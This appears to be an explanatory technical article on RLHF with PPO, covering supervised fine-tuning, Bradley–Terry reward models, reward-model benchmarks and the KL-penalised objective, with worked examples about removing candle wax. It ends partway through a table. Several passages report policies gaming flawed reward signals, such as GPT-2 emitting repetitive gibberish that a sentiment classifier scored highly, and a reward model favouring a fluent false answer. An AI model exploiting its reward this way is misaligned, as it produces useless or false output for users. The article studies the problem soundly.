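# Reinforcement learning from human feedback with PPO for training language models to follow instructions

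## What RLHF with PPO is and the ideas it uses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. It is used to turn a language model that continues text into one that follows instructions and holds a conversation. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model until its answers score well with the second. The algorithm in the best-known version is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. OpenAI used RLHF with PPO to train InstructGPT and then ChatGPT, and Anthropic used it for its first assistant.

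### Next-token prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Given some text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit. The text that a user supplies at the start is the prompt. If $x$ is the prompt and $y$ a continuation of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole continuation is the product of the token probabilities:

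$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A three-token continuation whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 therefore has probability 0.09.

Pretraining sets these probabilities. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its parameters to make each actual next token more probable. The result is called a pretrained model or base model, and it has not been trained specifically to follow a user's requests.

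Given the prompt "How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth?", a pretrained model could well continue with "How do I get red wine out of a carpet? How do I stop towels from smelling?" This is useless as a reply but a good prediction of web text, where the prompt may appear in a list of household questions. It may also head a page of good advice, or open a forum post whose author goes on to describe the tablecloth. Fortune (2022) similarly described how GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2, might respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with more phrases of the same sort.

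More knowledge does not fix this. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies the right name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attribute the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks. A prompt containing a few example questions and answers helps, because it makes an answer the likely continuation. Labellers, the people OpenAI paid to write and judge answers, preferred GPT-3's output with such a prompt to its output without one, but they preferred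 the trained models' output even more.

### Supervised fine-tuning and its limit

The obvious fix is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which labellers write good answers to a set of prompts and developers continue training the pretrained model on these examples. Lambert notes that the loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it usually counts only the tokens of the answer, so the model isn't trained to write the prompts. The resulting SFT model is likely to continue the wax question with an answer.

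But SFT trains the model to imitate. It raises the probability of the tokens a labeller wrote, without showing the model which of its own answers are better. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes several consequences. The loss does not separate important errors from trivial ones. Suppose the labeller wrote "scrape off the wax, then press with a warm iron". A model that favours "lift" over "scrape" is penalised in the same way as one that favours "hot" over "warm", though only the second error will scorch the cloth. The model also has to put probability on every demonstration, including the poor ones. And in training it always continues text that a person wrote, whereas in use it continues its own, where one odd choice can lead to another.

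In the post that launched ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) added that the ideal answer depends on what the model has learned, while a demonstration reflects what its writer knows. If a labeller looks up the melting point of paraffin and includes it in a demonstration, this trains the model to state a figure whether or not it has learned the right one.

SFT also did worse in practice at summarizing Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. Some of this advantage came from the feedback models writing longer summaries. For their 6.7-billion-parameter models, length explained about a third of the gap.

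### Judging an answer instead of writing one

RLHF relies on the fact that people can often recognise good work that they could not produce. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. It is hard to demonstrate a backflip in that body or to write a formula that rewards one, but anyone can watch two short clips and say which looks more like a backflip. The robot learned from 900 such comparisons, which took less than an hour to give.

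Much writing is also easier to judge than to produce. Someone who could not write a clear explanation of a tax rule may still be able to tell which of two explanations is clearer, and reading two answers is usually quicker than writing one. Comparisons also provide information that demonstrations lack, because they cover answers the model actually produces, including bad ones.

Raters compare outputs instead of scoring each one because people are inconsistent when they give absolute scores. Christiano and colleagues saw this with video clips, and Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) saw it again with text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. It is less clear whether comparisons also make better training data. Christiano and colleagues tested this with simulated raters that had access to the task's true reward. Comparisons worked much better than scores on the robot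 tasks, but neither was consistently better on Atari games.

The quality of a comparison is limited by what the judge can see, though. In the Atari game Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because the one- to two-second clips were too confusing to judge.

### Policy, reward and episode

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes actions that led to high rewards more likely. The system's policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in the current situation. A language model is already such a rule, where the situation is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The language model is therefore called the policy while reinforcement learning is training it.

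An episode is one complete attempt at the task. For InstructGPT, the model received a prompt and wrote one answer, and the episode ended when that answer was scored. The answer did not affect which prompt came next. Descriptions differ on what counts as an action. Stiennon and colleagues treat each token as a step, while Lambert treats the whole answer as one action. Both describe the same training, in which the policy produces an answer token by token and the reward model scores the complete answer.

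### One prompt through the three steps

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three steps, which became the standard method. The wax question illustrates these steps, with invented answers and scores.

In the first step, a labeller reads the question and writes a demonstration answer: "Let the wax harden and scrape off what you can. Then lay a paper towel over the mark and press it with a warm iron." InstructGPT had about 13,000 training prompts at this stage. SFT on this and other demonstrations produces a model that answers the question, sometimes well and sometimes badly.

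In the second step, the SFT model writes several answers to the wax question, say four. Answer A gives the full method, B leaves out the scraping, C advises boiling the cloth, and D turns to the history of candles. A labeller ranks them in that order, which gives six pairwise comparisons. OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, for prompts drawn from a set of about 33,000. The reward model is trained on these comparisons. It starts as a copy of the SFT model with the final layer replaced, so that it takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. Minimising its loss raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. After training, it might give A a score of 1.5 and C a score of −0.8.

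RLHF uses a reward model so that people don't have to score every attempt. Reinforcement learning needs all of those scores, and Christiano and colleagues judged it far too expensive to get them from people. They estimated that learning a reward model cut the amount of human interaction by roughly three orders of magnitude.

The third step uses PPO to train the policy, which begins as a copy of the SFT model. The policy receives the wax question without a demonstration and writes an answer, perhaps one that includes a warning to test the iron on a corner first. Suppose the reward model scores this answer 1.9, when answers to this prompt have typically scored about 1.0. PPO then makes the answer's tokens somewhat more likely in their context. If the score were 0.2, PPO would make them less likely. PPO also limits how much its objective can gain from changing any token's probability in a single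 update. InstructGPT's third step used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

The reward model was trained on only certain kinds of text, and its scores are less reliable on text unlike them. Training therefore keeps the policy close to a frozen reference model by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty grows with the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probability distribution is from the reference model's.

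Developers can repeat the second and third steps, collecting fresh comparisons of the improved policy's answers. Ouyang and colleagues did this only to a limited extent, and most of their comparisons were of answers from SFT models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic updated the reward model and the policy about once a week during the last phase of their project.

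OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced InstructGPT, suggests that this training mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that prompts could not easily bring out, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Lambert holds a similar view of training recipes that use little compute, but he doubts that it applies to the newest models, whose developers use far more of their compute for reinforcement learning.

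### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Researchers had trained agents on human ratings before 2017, but mostly on small problems. That year, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied the idea to deep neural networks, using the algorithms A2C and TRPO rather than PPO. They nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robots with 700 human comparisons per task, and had mixed success on Atari games with 5,500. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language, training GPT-2 with PPO and a KL penalty. They first trained it to continue text in a given style, which took only 5,000 comparisons, and then to summarise, where 60,000 comparisons produced models that mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Stiennon and colleagues tried summarisation again in 2020 with larger models and closer supervision of the labellers. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues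 trained InstructGPT to handle nearly anything a customer might type, and Bai and colleagues trained an assistant on open-ended chats in which people picked the better of two replies at each turn. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, including PPO, with some changes to the data. Its trainers wrote demonstration conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant.

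The three-step recipe is now one part of a longer process. According to Lambert, developers in late 2026 add many further stages, including reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

### Which model serves as the reference

Descriptions of RLHF often say that the penalty keeps the policy close to "the base model", but the phrase has referred to different models. It was literally accurate for most of the 2019 work by Ziegler and colleagues, who did not train on human-written demonstrations first and measured drift from the pretrained GPT-2. For the style tasks, however, they first trained GPT-2 further on a collection of books and used that version as the reference.

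Stiennon and colleagues ran SFT first and penalised drift from the SFT model, as did Ouyang and colleagues, and this has been the usual choice since. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the reference model as "often the SFT model", while *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) allows either a frozen copy of the SFT model or the pretrained one. Among the early systems, the notable exception was that of Bai and colleagues, who skipped SFT on demonstrations. They started from a "context-distilled" model and measured drift from that same model, which behaves without a prompt much as a pretrained model does after a prompt full of sample dialogues with a good assistant. When training runs in several rounds, the reference may change between rounds. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), it is the SFT model in the first round and the previous round's model after that.

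In most of these cases the reference is the model that reinforcement learning started from. A penalty towards a pretrained model pulls the policy back towards continuing text. This suited Ziegler and colleagues, who relied on the penalty to keep their continuations coherent and on topic. A penalty towards an SFT model pulls the policy back towards answering questions the way the labellers did. Because two papers may use different reference models, a KL divergence of 10 in one need not mean the same amount of change as a KL divergence of 10 in the other.

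## The reward model: turning human comparisons into a score

PPO needs a number for every answer the policy writes, but labellers only rank answers. The reward model learns to estimate hidden scores from these rankings, using a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under this formula, each choice is evidence about the hidden scores.

### From a comparison to a loss

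The Bradley–Terry model gives every competitor a score and lets the scores determine the chance of winning. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(x,y_1)}$ gives the form on the right, which is the sigmoid function $\sigma$ of the score difference. The odds that the first answer is preferred are therefore $e$ raised to that difference. If the scores are 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1, the odds are 2.72 to 1 and the probability is 73%. Elo chess ratings work the same way on a different scale, and Bai and colleagues equate one point of reward-model score with about 174 Elo points.

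Training looks for the scores that make the labellers' recorded choices most probable. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) present this as ordinary maximum likelihood. Multiply the probabilities of all the choices, take the logarithm so that the product becomes a sum, and flip the sign to get a loss to minimise. For a pair in which the labeller preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is

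$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

With the scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the labeller chose the higher-scoring answer. If the labeller chose the other one, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Larger gaps raise the stakes:

| Score difference | Chance that the higher-scoring answer wins | Loss if the labeller agrees | Loss if the labeller disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
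| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

This loss is lowest when the model's confidence matches the share of labellers who prefer each answer. Suppose that 73% of labellers prefer the first answer. The average loss is then 0.58 at a gap of 1, compared with 0.69 at a gap of 0 and 0.86 at a gap of 3. Each comparison contributes a gradient equal in size to the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice. At a gap of 1, each preference for the first answer widens the gap with a gradient of size 0.27, and each preference for the second narrows it with a gradient of size 0.73. Training settles at this gap because the two effects cancel when 73% of labellers prefer the first answer and 27% prefer the second.

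### Why only differences count

Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same probability and loss as 1.2 and 0.2. As Liu, Shi and Sun point out, comparisons can therefore determine only the differences between scores. Labellers always compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt wouldn't change the loss either. An answer about candle wax and a poem could both score 1.5 without being equally good. This affects PPO less than it might seem to, because PPO compares an answer's score with the usual score for answers to the same prompt. The size of a difference does matter, since doubling every score would turn a 73% prediction into an 88% one.

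Training leaves the zero point of the reward model's scores arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added a constant to the finished reward model so that the labellers' demonstrations scored 0 on average before they started PPO. Stiennon and colleagues did the same with human-written reference summaries. The shift doesn't change the rankings or the differences between scores, but it makes the scores easier to interpret, because a positive score means that an answer scores higher than the human-written ones do on average.

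### The network and its training data

To make a reward model, developers replace the language model's final layer, which normally outputs one number for each token in the vocabulary. Liu, Shi and Sun write a simple version of the replacement as $r(x,y) = \eta^\top \phi(x,y)$. $\phi$ is the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer, for example the values at the last token, and $\eta$ is a list of weights, one per value. In the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, $\phi$ has 12,288 values. If training changed only $\eta$, it would be logistic regression on the difference between two answers' representations. In practice, training changes the whole network, so the representation also adapts to the task.

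InstructGPT's final reward model started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language datasets, rather than from the SFT model. In an appendix, Ouyang and colleagues explain that they chose this starting point mostly for historical reasons, and that starting from plain GPT-3 or the SFT model gave similar results.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test, to label the data. Customers submitted 26,584 of the 33,207 training prompts, and the labellers wrote the rest. For each prompt, labellers rated each answer from 1 to 7 and then ranked the answers. Ranking made collecting comparisons faster because ordering nine answers takes less work than judging 36 separate pairs. Each ranking covered four to nine answers and so yielded 6 to 36 pairs, which puts the dataset between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus the ties, which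 the researchers dropped.

The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. With nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one pool, the reward model could meet the same answer in eight separate updates, and it overfitted within a single pass through the data. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in one batch and averaging their losses. For a prompt with $K$ answers, the loss is

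$$-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(y_w,\, y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Each answer now contributes to one update per pass through the data, and the averaging stops a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as a prompt with four. Processing a prompt's comparisons together also saves computation, because the network can score all nine answers in nine passes, whereas processing each pair separately would take at least 36. A batch of 64 prompts could hold up to 2,304 comparisons.

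OpenAI trained policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters but used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for all of them. It also initialised PPO's value model, a network that predicts the reward still to come, from the reward model. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but its training was less stable, which made it less suitable for initialising the value model. Using reward and value models of that size would also have greatly increased the compute PPO needed. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter model trained stably across a wide range of learning rates and led to equally good policies. Sharing one reward model also made it easier to compare policies of different sizes.

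Bai and colleagues at Anthropic instead trained reward models of up to 52 billion parameters, and concluded that larger ones were more robust when a policy trained against them for a long time. Using a reward model much smaller than the policy it scores is therefore a compromise, and OpenAI's preliminary experiments do not rule out drawbacks.

### How well the scores predict people's choices

The usual measure of a reward model is accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the answer the labeller chose. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for labellers in the training groups and 69.6% for those in the held-out group. The labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

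A reward model can match a labeller's choices more often than two labellers match each other, so InstructGPT's reward model may have had room to improve. Suppose that labellers split 84 to 16 on every pair. Two labellers picked at random then agree 73% of the time, but a model that always picks the majority's choice matches a labeller 84% of the time. If labellers are instead unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, two labellers still agree 73% of the time, but no model can do better than 73%. InstructGPT's reward model was close to the limit in the second case and well below it in the first, and the published figures do not show which case is closer to the truth.

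Reward models become more accurate with more data and more parameters, but each doubling adds only a little. Stiennon and colleagues trained models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters to score summaries, using between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, the three doublings from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons raised accuracy by little more than 3 points.

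Average accuracy doesn't show what a reward model has learned, so the same researchers tested theirs on altered summaries. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, their 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the correct version higher 97.2% of the time. When labellers made small edits to improve a summary, the model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate at which a separate group of people preferred it. But the model had also learned a bias towards longer summaries. When the improving edit made the summary shorter, the model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

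PPO uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order, so it matters whether a gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% preference. Bai and colleagues tested this calibration by grouping held-out pairs by score difference and checking how often labellers had chosen the higher-scoring answer. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the predicted curve very closely. One trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident, meaning that labellers chose the higher-scoring answer more often than the scores predicted. Accuracy also dropped when both answers were good, which suggests that a reward model becomes less useful as the policy improves.

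These results hold for answers like those in the training data. Anthropic's researchers wrote an example in which a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant admits that it doesn't know and suggests a Google search. In the other, it claims to have done such a search and explains the system fluently, but says there are 270 electors and 250 are needed to win, when the real figures are 538 and 270. The reward model scored the false answer far above the honest one. Bai and colleagues suggest that this may be because the training data contained only answers written by models. A policy that learned to write such false answers would have received high rewards, which is why developers gather fresh comparisons as the policy changes.

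### Whether preferences fit the formula

The reward model gives each response a single score, even when the qualities people care about conflict. Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that a reward model trained mainly on either quality did much worse than chance on the other. People prefer a polite refusal when judging harmlessness but not when judging helpfulness, so no single score can match both sets of judgements.

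A single reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons handled both reasonably well, and larger models did better on both. Because the score depends on the prompt as well as the answer, the model can learn to reward helping with a question about cake and refusing to plan a bank robbery. But someone still has to decide how much each quality counts. OpenAI told its labellers to put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same labeller could therefore have ranked the same two answers in opposite orders, so the score measures an answer's quality under the particular instructions the labellers followed.

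The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that the gaps between scores add up. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. Real preferences could instead be circular. People might choose A over B because it is more accurate, B over C because it is shorter, and C over A because it is friendlier. If each of these wins by 73%, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

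The formula allows for ordinary inconsistency because it gives the lower-scoring answer some chance of being chosen, and that chance is highest when the scores are close. Anthropic's calibration results support this, since the observed choices followed the predicted curve. They do not rule out circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because each point on the curve averages over many pairs and could hide them. OpenAI's data could not have shown such circles within one labeller's judgements, because a labeller who ranks nine answers in order cannot record one.

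The most doubtful assumption is that labellers share one set of preferences. Suppose that 60% of them prefer short answers and 40% prefer thorough ones. The reward model learns to score short answers about 0.4 higher, which accurately reflects the split. PPO then makes short answers more likely for every user, and the KL penalty is the only term in the objective that limits this shift. The model can end up giving short answers almost every time, even though 40% of labellers preferred thorough ones.

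The best evidence for shared preferences is that InstructGPT's reward models were only 2.8 points less accurate on labellers whose comparisons were not in the training data. But those labellers came from the same small team and had passed the same screening, so the result shows little about people in general. Ouyang and colleagues accept that the average labeller's preference may be the wrong target, for instance when a text mostly affects a minority group, and suggest models that can adapt to the preferences of different groups. Most comparisons had only one labeller, so their data rarely showed where people disagreed.

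### Benchmarks and what they predict

Researchers compare reward models on shared test sets. The first widely used one, *RewardBench* (2024), consists of prompts in areas such as chat, reasoning and safety, each with a better and a worse answer. Within about a year, the leading models scored above 90%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test of 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six domains, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original benchmark. The best model at publication scored 84.1% on average and 66.3% on precise instructions such as "answer without the letter u".

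The sixth domain, called Ties, covers questions with several equally correct answers, such as "name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than any gap among the correct ones. If "red" scored far above "green", PPO would train the policy to say "red" every time, even though both answers are equally correct.

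A high score on such a test does lead to a better policy with best-of-n sampling, in which the reward model only picks the best of several finished answers. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 answers to each prompt, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers.

The results with PPO were different. Each of 17 reward models was used to train the same SFT model, which averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tasks before PPO. Poor reward models produced worse policies, but those that scored between 49.8% and 68.5% on the benchmark produced about equally good ones, with averages near 60. A mismatch between the reward model and the policy mattered more. Results fell sharply when the two came from different base models or when the reward model had been trained on different kinds of prompts, even for reward models near the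 top of the benchmark.

Other papers have also found only weak links between reward model benchmark scores and results after RLHF. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the top models of the time, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after RLHF. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models capture individual preferences, predicted their performance in PPO better than two comparable benchmarks, but the rank correlation was only 0.37.

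Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. Best-of-n needs only the order of the answers, whereas PPO learns from the distances between their scores. If the true order of three likely answers is A, B, C, a reward model that scores them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 is perfectly accurate, but the policy barely changes because it receives almost the same reward whichever it writes. A reward model that scores them 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4 ranks B and C in the wrong order but pushes the policy strongly towards A. The researchers proved that the time the policy needs to improve by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance of these scores to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance a thousandfold therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long.

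To test this, Razin and colleagues used one strong reward model in place of human judgement and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several other reward models, after putting all the scores on a common scale. One that ranked answers perfectly but gave them very similar scores improved the policy more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. Across all the reward models used for training, the policy's quality after one pass through the data, as judged by the strong model, correlated at 0.83 with the variance of the scores and at −0.51 with accuracy on answers written by other models. The perfectly accurate model was artificial and probably accounts for part of the negative correlation. Accuracy also matters more in longer runs, because the policy eventually exploits the errors of an inaccurate reward model.

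Some reward model errors do no damage because the misjudged answer still scores below the policy's current average, so training makes it less likely anyway. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that an error can even help. Suppose the correct scores are 1.0 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre but much more common answer, and −1 for everything else. With these scores, the policy first shifts almost all its probability to the mediocre answer and can stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy moves straight to the best one.

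They used this idea to design a version of accuracy that ignores mistakes about answers scoring below the policy's average, and tested it with 13 reward models and four policies. It usually predicted the gains from training better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with those gains stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. This study and the one by Razin and colleagues used RLOO, a relative of PPO that needs less compute, in their main experiments, so the exact figures may not apply to PPO. But their findings agree with the PPO results of Malik and colleagues that a benchmark can identify bad reward models but is not much help in choosing among good ones.

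### Reward models that write before they judge

The reward models described so far give a score without explanation. A generative reward model is a language model that first writes an assessment of the answers and then gives a verdict. Models of this kind took second and third place on RewardBench 2 at its launch. Researchers can read the written assessment to check the reasons for a verdict, which are often not good.

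*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One reply is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points, while the other lectures about the amygdala. A judge can pick the sympathetic reply because of its bullet points. A benchmark would count that choice as correct, but it teaches the policy to write bullet points.

The researchers then compared two judges with nearly identical scores on a two-answer version of RewardBench 2, RRM-32B (88.5%) and Qwen3-14B (87.9%). They used each to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on separate tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. On the two-answer benchmark, 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on unsound reasons, compared with 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's. When the researchers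 rewarded judges in training only if both the verdict and the reasons were right, unsound reasons became less common and the resulting policies improved.

Two things weaken this evidence. First, Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model family as the policy, and Malik and colleagues had found that such a match matters, so unsound reasons may not explain the whole difference. Second, Google's Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. This makes its own rate of unsound reasons, the lowest in the comparison, hard to interpret.

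Another way to control what a judge rewards is to give it a rubric, which is a list of criteria for an answer. For the candle-wax question, the rubric might require the answer to tell the user to let the wax harden, mention scraping, and warn about scorching the cloth. The judge checks each item, and a weighted sum of the results can serve as the reward. The trade-offs between qualities are then written down, where people can inspect and change them, but someone still has to choose the weights. An answer can meet every criterion and still be bad in a way the list does not cover, and a judge can misapply good criteria. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) sorts the mistakes of rubric-based judges on RewardBench 2 by type, with a separate category for those that the rubric did not cause.

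Calibration matters for these judges too, and it is harder to maintain as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested this on questions with known answers by comparing the probability a judge gave that an answer was correct with how often answers given that probability were correct. On 25,600 answers that the policy wrote during training, the calibrated judge's average error was 0.074, about half the 0.141 of a standard judge built on the same model. Its average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy, so there was no sign that the policy had learned to fool it. The more accurate reward improved the policy less than might be expected, partly because neither judge's scores gave the policy much to learn from on some groups of answers.

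## The training objective: reward minus a penalty for drifting

The third step of RLHF uses a KL penalty to limit how far the policy drifts from the model it started as, because a policy trained only to maximise reward can learn to write nonsense that scores highly. Ziegler and colleagues showed this when they trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive tone. The reward came from a classifier trained to tell favourable Amazon reviews from unfavourable ones. Without the penalty, both continuations they printed for one passage read "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier had learned from real reviews, so its score for text like this meant very little.

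### KL divergence

To calculate the penalty, we have to measure how far the policy has moved from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives only three answers to the candle-wax question. It gives a bare instruction to use a warm iron with probability 0.6, a version that adds scraping with probability 0.3, and the full method with a warning about scorching with probability 0.1. After some training, the policy gives the same three answers with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

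The KL divergence of the policy $\pi$ from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, taken over the answers that the policy writes to a given prompt:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here the divergence is 0.2 × log(0.2/0.6) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.3) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or −0.22 + 0 + 0.80 = 0.58. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat. Individual terms can be negative, but the total cannot, because log u is never more than u − 1. The average of log(π_ref/π) is therefore at most the average of π_ref/π − 1, which is at most zero. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

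A real model has far too many possible answers to sum over, so developers estimate the divergence from the answers they sample.

### The objective

For prompts $x$ from the training set and answers $y$ from the policy, RLHF maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

with the divergence averaged over prompts. The coefficient β is the price of one nat of drift, in points of reward. Because the divergence is itself an average over the policy's answers, the same objective comes from giving each answer a penalised reward:

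$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Suppose the bare, scraping and full wax answers have rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and β is 1. The policy now writes the full answer five times as often as the reference model does, so that answer has a penalty of log 5 and scores 3 − 1.61 = 1.39. The scraping answer is as likely as before, so it has no penalty and scores 1. The bare answer is now three times rarer, so its penalty becomes a bonus and it scores 1.10. The policy's average score is 1.22, compared with 0.60 for the untrained reference model. A policy that always gave the full answer would score 3 − 2.30 = 0.70, so with this β it would be barely better than the untrained model.

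Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It encourages the policy to keep exploring and deters it from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. It also keeps the policy's answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on.

These two effects come from different halves of the log-ratio. The term −β log π rewards the policy for answers it rarely writes, which preserves variety. The term β log π_ref rewards it for answers that are likely under the reference model, which keeps the text sensible. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a policy with a bonus for variety alone. Its continuations used a wider range of words but were still gibberish, with phrases such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". The evidence is only a handful of printed samples from one artificial reward, but it suggests that variety alone would not have been enough.

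### The policy that maximises it

This objective has an exact solution for each prompt. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, finds it with a Lagrange multiplier. A shorter route uses an identity that Zhang (2026) states in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*. Write the objective for one prompt as a single sum and move the reward inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

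The bottom of the last fraction is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to 1. Let $Z$ be its sum over all answers, and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this back gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. It gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

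At β = 1 the wax answers get weights of 0.6 × 1, 0.3 × 2.72 and 0.1 × 20.1, which sum to 3.42. Dividing by that sum gives 0.18, 0.24 and 0.59. Other values of β give very different policies:

| | Bare answer | With scraping | Full method | Average reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| β = 10 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.005 |
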